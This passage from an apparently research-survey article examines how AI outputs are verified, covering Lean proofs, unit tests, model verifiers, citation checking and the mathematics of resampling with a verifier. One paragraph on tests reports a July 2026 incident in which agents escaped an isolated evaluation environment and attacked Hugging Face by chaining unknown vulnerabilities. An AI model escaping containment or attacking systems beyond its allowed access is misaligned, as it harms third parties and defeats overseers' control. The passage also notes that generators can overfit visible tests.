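The main limitation is that each kind of question needs its own verifier program and, with current methods, its own trained model. In theory, interactive proofs exist for a very large class of problems, including every yes-or-no question that a computer can decide using memory that grows at most polynomially with the question's length. But somebody still has to design the proof system. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms in 2010, and they described devising a suitable certificate as an art that was still developing.

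### What Lean checks and what it leaves open

Formal proofs remove the need for a different type of certificate for each kind of question. In Lean, the author writes a claim in Lean's notation, followed by a proof or commands that Lean uses to build one. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step of the finished proof follows from the axioms and definitions. The result doesn't depend on whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the commands, or on how many earlier attempts failed.

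This strictness excludes some correct answers. The kernel rejects a proof with a missing step even if any mathematician could fill it in, whereas the final model call in Pseudo-Formalization can accept a proof with harmless gaps. A generator that has found a correct argument may still fail to write it in a form that Lean accepts.

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal claim follows from the axioms and definitions that the proof uses. A careful user asks Lean to list the axioms, because an author can add an unproved assumption as a new axiom. An author can also leave a gap with a placeholder called "sorry", which Lean flags with a warning. Software can easily detect both problems, but it is harder to tell whether the formal claim means the same as the original question.

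Suppose a question asks whether two different positive whole numbers can have a difference of zero, which is impossible. If the translator declares *x* and *y* as natural numbers in Lean, the claim that such a pair exists becomes provable. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so subtraction stops at zero and 3 − 5 = 0. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because the claim is true under that definition of subtraction, but it is not the claim in the question.

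A translator may also make a more ordinary mistake, such as leaving out a condition or adding an assumption that makes the problem easier. If the assumptions contradict each other, any statement can be proved from them, and the kernel will accept the proof.

A formal proof therefore reduces how much the reader has to judge. The reader no longer has to follow the argument, but still has to check that the formal claim and its definitions match the question. This can be much less work, since the claim may take only a few lines when the proof takes thousands. There is more to check when Lean's library does not cover the subject and the author has to supply the definitions.

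Kang and Kim require that the formal system be fixed before anyone chooses a statement to prove, since otherwise a person could pick axioms that make any statement provable. It also makes sense for the user to settle the formal claim before the generator tries to prove it. A generator that does its own translation of the question may drift towards a version that it can prove.

When a model produces many proofs, Lean can check them without human help, but a reviewer who wants to know what they establish still has to read every claim. In October 2026 OpenAI published a catalogue of mathematical manuscripts by an internal model that had received roughly four thousand problems. By 9 October it listed 719 manuscripts, many of them with Lean versions. Kang and Kim report that the catalogue of Lean versions gave its review status as unchecked.

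### Tests as partial certificates

Programmers more often rely on tests. A unit test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. Passing the test certifies only that the program gives this output for this input.

Suppose a model writes a program to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the tests check that it returns 53 for 212 and 159, and 4 for 12 and 8. A program that only subtracts the second number from the first passes both tests. It returns 6 instead of 2 for 10 and 4, but the tests don't include that pair.

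A failed test is a complete certificate that the program is wrong, as long as the expected output is right. A passed test is only a partial certificate that the program is right. If a program gives wrong outputs on a share *q* of inputs, the chance that *n* randomly chosen tests all miss the fault is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1% of inputs, 100 tests miss it about 37% of the time and 300 tests miss it about 5% of the time. These figures assume that the generator could not see the tests. A generator that can see them may write a program that handles those inputs and few others, so passing the tests would be weak evidence that the program is correct.

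Certificates can make it possible to check a program's answers on inputs that ordinary tests don't cover. To write an ordinary test, someone must already know the right output, so testers can cover only a few inputs. McConnell and colleagues point out that a certifying program can be tested on every input, because the checker needs only the witness, not a known right output. If the subtraction program also had to supply multipliers, the checker would reject its answer of 6 for 10 and 4 the first time a user asked for it, because 6 does not divide 10.

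The gap between passing tests and being correct is widest in security, where being correct means that no possible input breaks the system. Kang and Kim discuss a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated evaluation environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that the environment had passed testing and validation, but that the agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Because one working attack is enough to show that a system is unsafe, a proof of safety must cover every attack. Kang and Kim argue that even such a proof leaves some risk, which it moves elsewhere.

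### When a language model does the checking

The guarantees above assume that a program runs the check. A language model that reads "13 × 17 = 221" may do the multiplication or just accept the line because it looks right. Two studies from 2026 show how reliably models apply exact rules that separate good cases from bad ones, though neither study used certificates in the strict sense.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided LLM Reasoning for Error Diagnosis in Vehicle Routing Problems*, asked GPT-4.1 to find errors in the data for delivery-planning problems, rather than in proposed routes. The data list where customers are, how much each one needs and what the vehicles can do. The researchers planted up to 200 errors across 20 datasets for each version of the problem.

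When GPT-4.1 simply read the data, it found between 83% and 92% of the errors in which a customer's demand exceeded a vehicle's capacity. It found none of the faulty time windows for customer deliveries and none of the errors involving a limit on travel distance.

A faulty time window takes more calculation to find than a capacity error, which shows up when the reader compares two numbers, such as a demand of 120 and a capacity of 100. To check a time window, the reader first has to work out the distance from the depot to the customer. If the depot is at (0, 0) and the customer is at (30, 40), the distance is 50. The researchers set the faulty window to open at 0.7 times the distance and close at 0.9 times, here from 35 to 45, so the vehicle always arrives too late. To find such errors, the model has to repeat this calculation for about 50 customers.

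In a second condition, the model wrote code to check the data, then used the output from running that code to write its report. The table gives the share of planted errors, including simple formatting errors, that the model found.

| Rules in the problem | Model reads the data | Model writes checking code |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity only | 87% | 99% |
| Capacity and time windows | 67% | 95% |
| Capacity and a distance limit | 60% | 100% |
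| All the rules combined | 31% | 98% |

Asking the model to reason step by step helped much less, raising the score with time windows from 66.5% to 69%. On valid data for seven versions of the problem, the model reported 31 nonexistent errors when it read the data itself and none when it used code.

The prompt for the code may account for some of this gain, because it included an instruction to check whether a vehicle can feasibly travel between the depot and each customer. That calculation exposes the planted time-window and distance errors. The models are also old. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 showed the same pattern, but a current model might do more of the arithmetic without being told to write code. A checker that a model writes is also weaker than one that a person has proved correct, because the model may leave out a rule, and running the code correctly doesn't fix that omission.

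The second study used newer models and found an even sharper split. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) examines AI agents that change computer network settings. Before the system declares a job finished, it collects observations from the routers into a dossier, and a verifier decides whether the dossier supports declaring the job finished.

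The researchers took six sound dossiers and made four altered copies of each. The first copy contained an outdated snapshot, and the second attributed an output to a command that was not on the approved list. In the third, a later observation contradicted an earlier one. The fourth presented a monitoring summary as raw device output. All four defects were visible in the text.

| Verifier | Sound dossiers accepted | Altered dossiers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
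|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 | 50% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex Spark | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 | 50% |
| Rule-based checker | 6 of 6 | 0 of 24 | 100% |

Each model judged every dossier three times and never changed its verdict, so rerunning the check would not have revealed the problem. Asking the other model for a second opinion would not have revealed it either.

The rule-based checker's perfect score is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere, because the researchers wrote its rules for these four defects and the 30 dossiers come from only six situations. The researchers themselves say that it is not a general solution. The models' failure is more informative, although a prompt that listed the possible defects might have helped them. In *Critical or Compliant?*, such a list greatly improved the detection of missing steps.

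Another experiment in the study tested defects that don't show in an observation's content. In 27 cases, the observation came from the wrong router, replaced another record, or was out of date. A baseline that checked only the content accepted all 27. Fixed rules that compared each record's source, identity and age with the requirements rejected all 27 and accepted all nine sound cases. In 18 of the rejected cases the network was working, so the rules rejected a correct conclusion because its evidence was invalid. A certificate checker does the same when a correct answer comes with an invalid witness.

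The full system accepts a job as finished only if it passes the fixed rules and a model verifier also approves it, so the model cannot overrule a failed check. In these experiments the model added nothing beyond the rules, and Zhang, Huang and Qiu call its benefit unproven. They suggest testing it on unfamiliar observations for which no exact rule exists, since a model's judgement might help there.

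Like formal proofs, the rules cover only the requirements that somebody wrote down, so the system may accept an incomplete job if a requirement is missing. The rules also assume that the routers report the state of the network accurately. A rule can confirm that a record came from a particular router and that nobody changed it afterwards, but a compromised router could send a false report that passes every check.

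## What can serve as a witness for a factual claim?

The best witness for a factual claim, such as the date Toyota first came to the United States, is usually a quotation from a source. No calculation can prove such a claim in the way that 13 × 17 = 221 proves 221 is composite. A program can confirm that the source exists and contains the quotation, but it takes judgement to decide whether the passage supports the claim and whether the source is right. Recent systems cite pages that don't support their claims far more often than pages that don't exist.

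### Why reasoning from memory is weak support

The Toyota question comes from Tu and colleagues, who prompted Qwen3-8B to answer from its internal knowledge. The model's reasoning starts with the claim that Toyota began exporting cars to the United States in the 1950s, followed by claims that the first one sold there was a Toyopet Corona in 1958 and that Toyota set up its first American dealership that same year. The model answers 1958, which its reasoning describes as the commonly accepted year, although the reasoning also mentions that some sources might give 1957, the reference answer.

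A verifier can redo each step of an arithmetic solution without looking anything up, but each step of this explanation is another fact from memory. Besides the original date, the verifier now has to check the date of the first sale, the name of the car, the date the dealership opened and a claim about what most sources accept. If it can't recall when Toyota arrived, it is unlikely to recall when the first dealership opened. The two 1958 dates don't confirm each other, because the same model produced both from memory. The remark about 1957 helps narrow down which years to look up, but it doesn't show which one is right.

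Tu and colleagues note that judging a chain of reasoning usually takes more ability than judging the answer, because the verifier has to check several facts and the links between them. They doubt that a model can reliably judge the reasoning if it can't judge the answer. This fits their results on Natural Questions, where the smaller verifiers accepted more wrong answers after reading the reasoning.

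### Four checks on a quotation

A quotation is better support because it points to text the generator did not write. Suppose Qwen3-8B had answered "1958" and quoted a motoring website: "Toyota sold its first car in America in 1958." (The website and the sentence are invented.) A verifier would have four things to check.

| Check | What it takes | Result for the Toyota answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A program | Yes, the link opens a page |
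| Does the quotation appear in it? | A program | Yes, a text search finds the sentence |
| Does the passage support the claim? | Judgement | Only partly: it dates the first sale, but Toyota may have arrived before it sold a car |
| Is the source right? | Judgement and other evidence | Unknown: the website may have the wrong year, and the page alone can't settle this |

The answer passes both of the program's checks but is wrong. The website could be right about the first sale without supporting 1958 as the year Toyota arrived. Another page might say that Toyota arrived in 1958, which would support the answer but be false.

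A page on the right topic may also fail to support the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum, with a link to a calculus textbook. The link works and the book covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums.

### GopherCite and the first generative search engines

In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) built the quotation check into the generator. They trained GopherCite, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, to answer questions and support its answers with quotations from pages found through Google Search. Whenever the model began a quotation, the software allowed only text that matched the retrieved page exactly. People then judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it.

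Raters found the answers from GopherCite's best versions both plausible and supported by their quotations on 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that asked for an explanation. On TruthfulQA's misleading questions, raters found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but judged only 22.4% truthful when they compared the same answers with reference answers. At least 36.9% of the answers were therefore untrue even though raters had found them plausible and supported.

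When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that mentions the company's slogan, "it gives you wings". The page exists, contains the quotation and is right about the slogan, but GopherCite mistakenly treated an advertising slogan as evidence of what the drink does. Menick and colleagues point out that the quotation format encourages such answers. If no page states that Red Bull can't make wings grow, the model has nothing to quote in support of a true answer. Other true claims have no short passage to support them. To show that no US president was ever an AI researcher, for example, the model would have to list every president's occupations.

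Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, audited four commercial systems (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) with 1,450 queries. Human annotators found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and that 74.5% of the citations supported their attached sentence. Responses that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because some systems copied or closely paraphrased their sources. Copied text is easy to support but may not answer the question.

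### Which checks do recent citations fail?

Later studies measure the checks separately, mostly on "deep research" agents, which run many web searches and write long reports with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested whether cited pages exist. Across ten models and agents, between 5% and 18% of links did not work. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, which suggests that those pages never existed, although some may have been real because the archive is incomplete.

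This failure is largely fixable, because a program can detect it. Rao and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro run a link checker and revise their answers, and they report that dead links fell to under 1%. However, their breakdown still lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented, and the checker could not classify 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had flagged.

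Cited pages that don't support the claim are a much bigger problem than broken links or off-topic pages. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models write cited reports and used a language model to compare each claim with the cited page. For the eleven proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini worst.

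When models searched more, the pages they cited supported a smaller share of their claims. Cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims when it could make only two tool calls, such as web searches, but 17% when it could make 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. Over 92% of links still worked and over 92% of pages were still on topic, so a verifier that checked only those two things would have missed the drop. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they combine many sources.

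Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, found a similar pattern inside three open-source research systems, where several agents pass information along before one writes the report. They checked each agent's sentences against the material it had received, and counted both unsupported statements and missing citations as mistakes. In one system, the agent that summarised single pages made mistakes in 0.9% of sentences. In another, the agent that summarised all the results of a search made mistakes in 62%.

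Exact quotations from single pages did well, but in two of the systems, 3.8% and 6.4% of the extracted passages had lost context they needed, so the full page did not support them as they stood. A text search would still find these passages on the page. Hirsch and colleagues then gave the report-writing agent raw passages instead of another agent's notes and told it not to use information without a citation. With both changes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by about 5 percentage points.

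### How well do models judge support?

The support figures depend on the verifier that produced them. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, tested five automatic verifiers on 208 human-labelled pairs of scientific claims and passages. The table converts their results into acceptance rates. Here, accepting a claim means judging that the passage supports it, not that the claim is true.

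| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 46% | 72% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 8% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 8% | 69% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 4% | 63% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 3% | 61% |

AttrScore-3B, a small model trained for this task, accepted nearly twice as many supported claims as GPT-4o, but also almost six times as many unsupported ones. The two models differ mainly in how strict they are. When Goo and colleagues compared the scores behind the verdicts of AttrScore-3B, GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI, all three separated supported from unsupported claims about equally well.

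A verifier's strictness has a large effect on published results. On the same set of AI-written answers, the five verifiers marked between about 3% and 18% of citations as unsupported. They also often rejected different citations, with one verifier accepting 60% to 80% of those another had flagged. The percentages from Onweller and colleagues are therefore more useful for comparing models within their study than as absolute rates of unsupported claims.

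Newer models are good at judging whether a source supports a simple factual claim, but not at judging harder material. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 judge 160 claims, 40 from each of four datasets with human labels. The models agreed with the labels 93% and 88% of the time on short factual claims, but only 58% and 63% on claims from answers to experts' questions. Agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.83 between the two models but only about 0.47 between the models and people. So a second model's agreement is weak evidence that the first model's verdict is correct.

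Model verifiers can also be too lenient. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a model agreed 69% of the time on whether sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researchers had rejected. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) reported higher agreement, 80% to 95% for three models, but the model that agreed least with people again tended to be lenient.

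A verifier could judge perfectly whether a passage supports a claim and still be wrong about whether the claim is true. Goo and colleagues showed this by running their chosen verifier on PubMedQA, where the labels record whether the answer to a medical research question is yes or no. Its verdicts had almost no relation to the labels (κ = 0.02). They had expected this, because the verifier only checks for support.

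### Does a quotation improve the verdict?

None of these studies compares how many right and wrong answers a verifier accepts when it sees the same answers with and without a quotation. Menick and colleagues come closest, with human raters. They paired reference answers to the factual questions with evidence of different quality and recorded how often raters found each answer plausible and supported by the evidence.

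| Evidence shown with the reference answer | Plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| Paragraph chosen by human annotators | 83.5% |
| Sentence with the most similar wording | 51.3% |
| First sentence of the article | 19.1% |
| Random sentence from the article | 3.5% |

The raters paid attention to the evidence and did not accept an answer just because it came with a quotation. But they judged whether the quotation supported the answer, not whether the answer was true, and the test did not include a matching set of wrong answers, so it can't show whether quotations reduce false acceptances. The two ratings on TruthfulQA don't show this either, because raters judged support when they saw the quotation and truth when they saw reference answers instead.

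The closest evidence for model verifiers comes from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, in which a verifier found more errors and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the source document. A fact-checker's notes also helped in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Neither study let the generator choose evidence to support its own answer. A direct test would have to include wrong answers paired with the most convincing genuine quotations the generator could find, because those quotations could mislead the verifier.

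### Claim records that a program can check

Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes a standard record that AI agents would attach to their claims so that an auditor could check them later. The protocol, Pramana, takes its name from a term in Indian philosophy for the means of valid knowledge. Each record contains the claim, who made it, when, and which of four kinds of ground it rests on:

- **Measurement:** the checker fetches the original data and compares the values.
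- **Citation:** the checker fetches the source and looks for the quoted excerpt.
- **Inference:** the checker applies the stated rule to the premises again.
- **Analogy:** the checker recalculates how similar the case is to a reference case.

The result of a check is "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". No language model is used to check measurements and citations, so anyone who repeats the check on the same source gets the same result. Checks of inferences and analogies are reproducible in this way only if a fixed procedure, such as a theorem prover, does the checking. If a commercial language model does it, an auditor can repeat the check but may get a different result.

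A citation record stores the source's address, the exact excerpt, the time of retrieval and a hash of the source. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, and in practice any change to the text changes the code. The checker fetches the source again, rejects the record if the hash differs, and then searches for the excerpt. Passing shows that the source contains the quoted words and has not changed since the agent retrieved it. The hash rule can reject a sound citation, for example if the publisher has since corrected an unrelated spelling mistake.

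The record therefore certifies what a document contains, but not that the contents are true. The invented motoring website would pass even if its date were wrong. Kadaboina acknowledges that Pramana does not stop someone from publishing false text at an address they control and then citing it. An auditor can see which address the record names, but still has to decide whether to trust it.

Selective quotation would pass too. In one of Kadaboina's examples, an insurance agent quotes a pricing policy that sets conditions on an applicant's debt and credit score. Suppose the policy's next sentence excludes anyone who has recently made a claim. An excerpt that stops before that sentence is still in the document, so the checker finds it. The hash covers the whole policy, so an auditor can confirm they have the same document and read the missing sentence, but the program will not detect the omission.

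No experiment has yet shown that such records help a verifier reject wrong answers. Kadaboina used software to check the protocol's rules in a small formal model, including the rule that a claim shown to a user must have a verification entry. The accompanying pilot tested language models that review code, and Kadaboina states that the pilot does not validate the protocol.

Menick and colleagues suggest that a second agent could search for quotations against the claim, which would make selective quotation easier to detect. For the Toyota answer, that agent might find a page that gives the year as 1957. The verifier would then have two genuine quotations with different dates and need to decide whether they describe the same event and which source to trust.

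## How should a system of generators and verifiers choose its format?

The best format depends on what the system does with a verdict. A system that can keep generating answers until one passes needs a format that lets few wrong answers through, even if the verifier also rejects many right ones. A system that gets one attempt, or that is looking for rare right answers, needs a format with which the verifier rejects few right answers. Davis and colleagues did not compare formats in their 2024 experiments, but their mathematics can be used to calculate a format's effect from the rates at which the verifier accepts right and wrong answers.

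### A verifier that goes through several proposals

Davis and colleagues call their design a verifier-based judge. It works in four steps:

1. The generator answers the same question in *K* separate calls, each time with an explanation.
2. A program shuffles the *K* proposals, and the verifier judges them one at a time.
3. The system returns the first proposal that the verifier accepts.
4. If the verifier rejects all of them, the system returns one at random.

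Let *g* be the share of proposals that are right, *a* the true acceptance rate and *b* the false acceptance rate. A proposal is right and passes with probability *ga*, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − *g*)*b*. The sum of the two, *s*, is the chance that any one proposal passes. For the system to return a right answer at the third proposal, say, the verifier must reject two proposals and then accept a right one, which has probability (1 − *s*)² × *ga*. Adding this up over all *K* positions, and then adding the chance that the random pick in step 4 happens to be right, gives

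accuracy = (*ga* ÷ *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴷ) + *g*(1 − *a*) × (1 − *s*)ᴷ⁻¹

The first term is the share of accepted proposals that are right, multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one proposal. The second term is usually tiny. In Davis and colleagues' own formula, the random answer comes from all possible answers instead of the *K* proposals, which makes almost no difference in the examples below. The derivation assumes that the proposals are independent and that every question is equally hard.

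As *K* grows, the accuracy approaches

*ga* ÷ (*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*)

This limit is easier to understand as odds. If the generator is right 20% of the time, the odds that a proposal is right are 1 to 4. If the verifier accepts the proposal, those odds are multiplied by *a*/*b*. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones therefore raises the odds to 9 to 4, which is a 69% chance that the accepted proposal is right. Davis and colleagues prove that with enough proposals the system beats a single call whenever *a* is greater than *b*, unless the generator is always right or always wrong.

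### What the 2024 experiments found

The factoring test used products of two three-digit primes. GPT-4o factored 3.7% of them in a single call, and the system with ten proposals factored 36.6%. As a verifier, GPT-4o accepted 97% of correct factorisations and about 10% of wrong ones.

These numbers are inconsistent. With *g* = 0.037, *a* = 0.97 and *b* = 0.10, the formula gives about 21% for ten proposals. Even a perfect verifier would reach only 31%, the chance that at least one of ten independent proposals is right. Without independence, the limit rises only to 37% (ten times 3.7%), and reaching it would require that no two proposals are ever right about the same number. Chance can't explain the gap either, since the test had 10,000 examples.

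Davis and colleagues write that the result agrees closely with their theory, so one of the inputs is probably misreported. Their table gives the gain as 29.9 points, but a rise in accuracy from 3.7% to 36.6% is a gain of 32.9. A gain of 29.9 would fit a starting accuracy of 6.7%, for which the formula predicts about 34%. The experiment is decent evidence that the design helps with factoring, but not of how much it helps.

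On MMLU exam questions, three proposals raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 81.2% to 84.0%. Accuracy rose 8.8 points in abstract algebra and 8.7 in formal logic but fell 0.3 in geography. Davis and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of subject, because a verifier can recheck a derivation, but rechecking doesn't help with a fact it doesn't know. Geography is a weak example, because the model already got 93% right and had little room to improve. College chemistry is more puzzling, because it presumably needs a fair amount of calculation, yet accuracy rose only 0.3 points from 66%.

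In 18 of the 145 electrical engineering questions, only one of the three proposals was right, and the system returned it 10 times. In another 17, two proposals were right, and the system returned one of them 16 times. A majority vote over the same proposals would have got all 17 questions in the second group right, but at most about 6 in the first, and that many only if the two wrong answers always differed. The verifier therefore beat voting by at least about three questions, a small margin.

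### How the format changes the result

The format affects the formula's result mainly by changing *a* and *b*. In the table, *g* and *a* stay at their values from the factoring test, 3.7% and 97%, while the false acceptance rate falls.

| False acceptance rate | 10 proposals | 30 proposals | 100 proposals | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 1% | 29% | 59% | 78% | 79% |
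| 0% | 31% | 67% | 97% | 100% |

Cutting false acceptances from 10% to 1% adds about 8 points with ten proposals, because most of the time none of them is right. With a hundred proposals, it adds about 51 points. With the first verifier, proposals after the thirtieth add almost nothing, since it has usually accepted a wrong one by then. For factoring, the verifier in the last row needs very little computation, because an ordinary program can multiply the two factors.

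The format may also change *g*. A generator that has to write checkable solutions may solve fewer problems, although having a separate translator model write them can avoid most of that loss.

The Natural Questions results from Tu and colleagues are a harder test because showing the reasoning moved both acceptance rates in the same direction. The table applies the formula to Qwen3-8B's answers, 23.2% of which were right.

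| Verifier | What it sees | 3 proposals | 10 proposals | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Bare answer | 32% | 34% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer with reasoning | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Bare answer | 41% | 49% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Answer with reasoning | 39% | 62% | 69% |

The system should withhold the reasoning when Qwen3-8B is the verifier. When Claude is the verifier, the system should show the reasoning, but only if it can generate at least four proposals. Showing the reasoning is better in that case even though it lowered Claude's balanced accuracy, because the system can recover from a wrong rejection by generating another answer, but not from a wrong acceptance. The higher figures are optimistic, since a model that doesn't know a date will probably not produce it on the tenth attempt.

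If the system gets only one answer per question, the choice of format depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Per 500 answers to Natural Questions, the reasoning made Claude reject 40 more right answers and accept 81 fewer wrong ones. Including the reasoning is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is at least half as bad as rejecting a right one. If 94% of the answers were right and Claude accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the reasoning would make it reject about 162 more right answers and accept about 6 fewer wrong ones. Including it would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer were at least about 26 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

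### When more attempts do harm

In the formula, more proposals never hurt as long as *a* is greater than *b*, but they can hurt when questions differ in difficulty, as real questions do. Suppose a system faces 100 questions that the generator gets right half the time and 100 that it never gets right. The verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the system returns nothing if the verifier rejects every proposal.

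| Proposals per question | Right answers returned | Wrong answers returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 15 |
| 3 | 79 | 36 |
| 10 | 90 | 75 |

After three proposals, the system has found most of the right answers it will find. Further attempts go mainly to the impossible questions, where any answer the verifier accepts is wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to stop at three proposals. With a format that cuts the false acceptance rate to 1%, ten proposals would return 99 right answers and 11 wrong ones, so it would make sense to continue past three.

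Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They used the unit tests from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as verifiers, then ran much more thorough tests to see which of the accepted programs were correct. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free, and for some weak models it was zero. Weaker models also wrote a larger share of programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the thorough ones, so some of them could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o no matter how many times they tried.

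When problems differ in difficulty, the formula also overstates how often at least one proposal is right. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B solves competition problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer for 96% of them. Using the measured solve rates, the figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

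Taking a majority vote over repeated calls to the verifier is not a reliable substitute for a better format. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer but also accepts a certain kind of wrong answer 70% of the time. A majority of three calls accepts such an answer 78% of the time, so the extra calls raise the error rate. Iyengar proves that majority voting lowers the limit exactly when it raises the false acceptance rate by a larger factor than the true acceptance rate. Language-model verifiers met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight verifiers.

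### Which model should do the checking?

The acceptance rates depend on the pairing of generator and verifier as much as on the format. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems. They measured each pairing by its *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. This equals the long-run improvement given by Davis and colleagues' formula. In a check with 144 pairings, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement from resampling, and did so better with ten attempts than with three.

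Verifiers from a different model family than the generator gave the largest gains, and models that checked their own answers gave the smallest. For the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, self-checking gained almost nothing. One likely reason is that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The other reason is that verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the generator's solutions more closely resembled their own.

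Accuracy at judging answers was a poor guide to how much a model gained from self-checking. Models that solved more problems also judged more answers correctly, but self-checking did not improve their results more. Self-checking helped more on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics problems than on questions that depend on recalled facts. It also helped less on matrix multiplication, which makes sense because there is no obvious shortcut for checking the product.

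Lu and colleagues did not vary the format, so we can't tell from their results whether a good format makes up for a badly matched verifier. But the results do imply that a format tested with one pair of models needs to be tested again when either model changes.

### Checking or voting?

A system with several proposals can return the most common answer without a verifier, which takes no additional model calls. To be useful, a verifier has to outperform this method, not just a single call to the generator.

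Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, worked out how good the verifier has to be. They had small models answer each mathematics problem four times. On part of the GSM8K problems, an answer with three of the four votes was right 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time. Those odds are about 3.5 to 1 and 0.11 to 1, a ratio of about 32, so overturning a three-to-one vote is justified only if the verifier's approval multiplies the odds by more than that. This multiplier, again *a*/*b*, needs to be about 10 when the votes split two, one and one, and anything above 1 is enough to break a two-two tie.

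When the small models checked their own answers, *a*/*b* was only 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH-500. For gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, the ratios were 47.5 and 11.8. The table shows how accuracy changed. JEEBench consists of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Small model checks itself, structured verdict | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
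| gpt-oss-120b checks, structured verdict | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b checks, free-form verdict | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| Best possible choice among the four answers | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

Agrawal and colleagues compared two formats for the verifier's verdict. For the structured verdict, gpt-oss-120b had to quote the facts each solution relied on, mark whether each fact matched the problem, and list the conditions the method required. For the free-form verdict, it read the same solutions and could reason in any form. The free-form version did better on all three sets and used fewer tokens. The structured version rarely approved a wrong answer, but on JEEBench it approved only 25% of the right ones. The researchers, who had designed the structured version, could not explain why it was so strict.

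The comparison omits an obvious baseline of having gpt-oss-120b solve the problems itself. If it did better alone than as a verifier, there would be little reason to use the small models. gpt-oss-120b also helped select half of the problems, though the gains held up on the other half.

Voting also helps decide when to call the verifier. In this system, the verifier ran only when the four answers disagreed, so it skipped 74% of the GSM8K problems. On JEEBench it skipped only 10%, and the unanimous answer was wrong on nearly half of those.

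### When right answers are rare

Some systems hand every accepted answer to an expert. If only a few of the answers are right, losing one may be worse than wasting an afternoon on a wrong one. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore fix the share of right solutions that the verifier may reject, for instance at 5%, and then minimise the false acceptance rate. The number of solutions an expert has to read for each right one is

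1 + (1 − *g*)*b* ÷ *ga*

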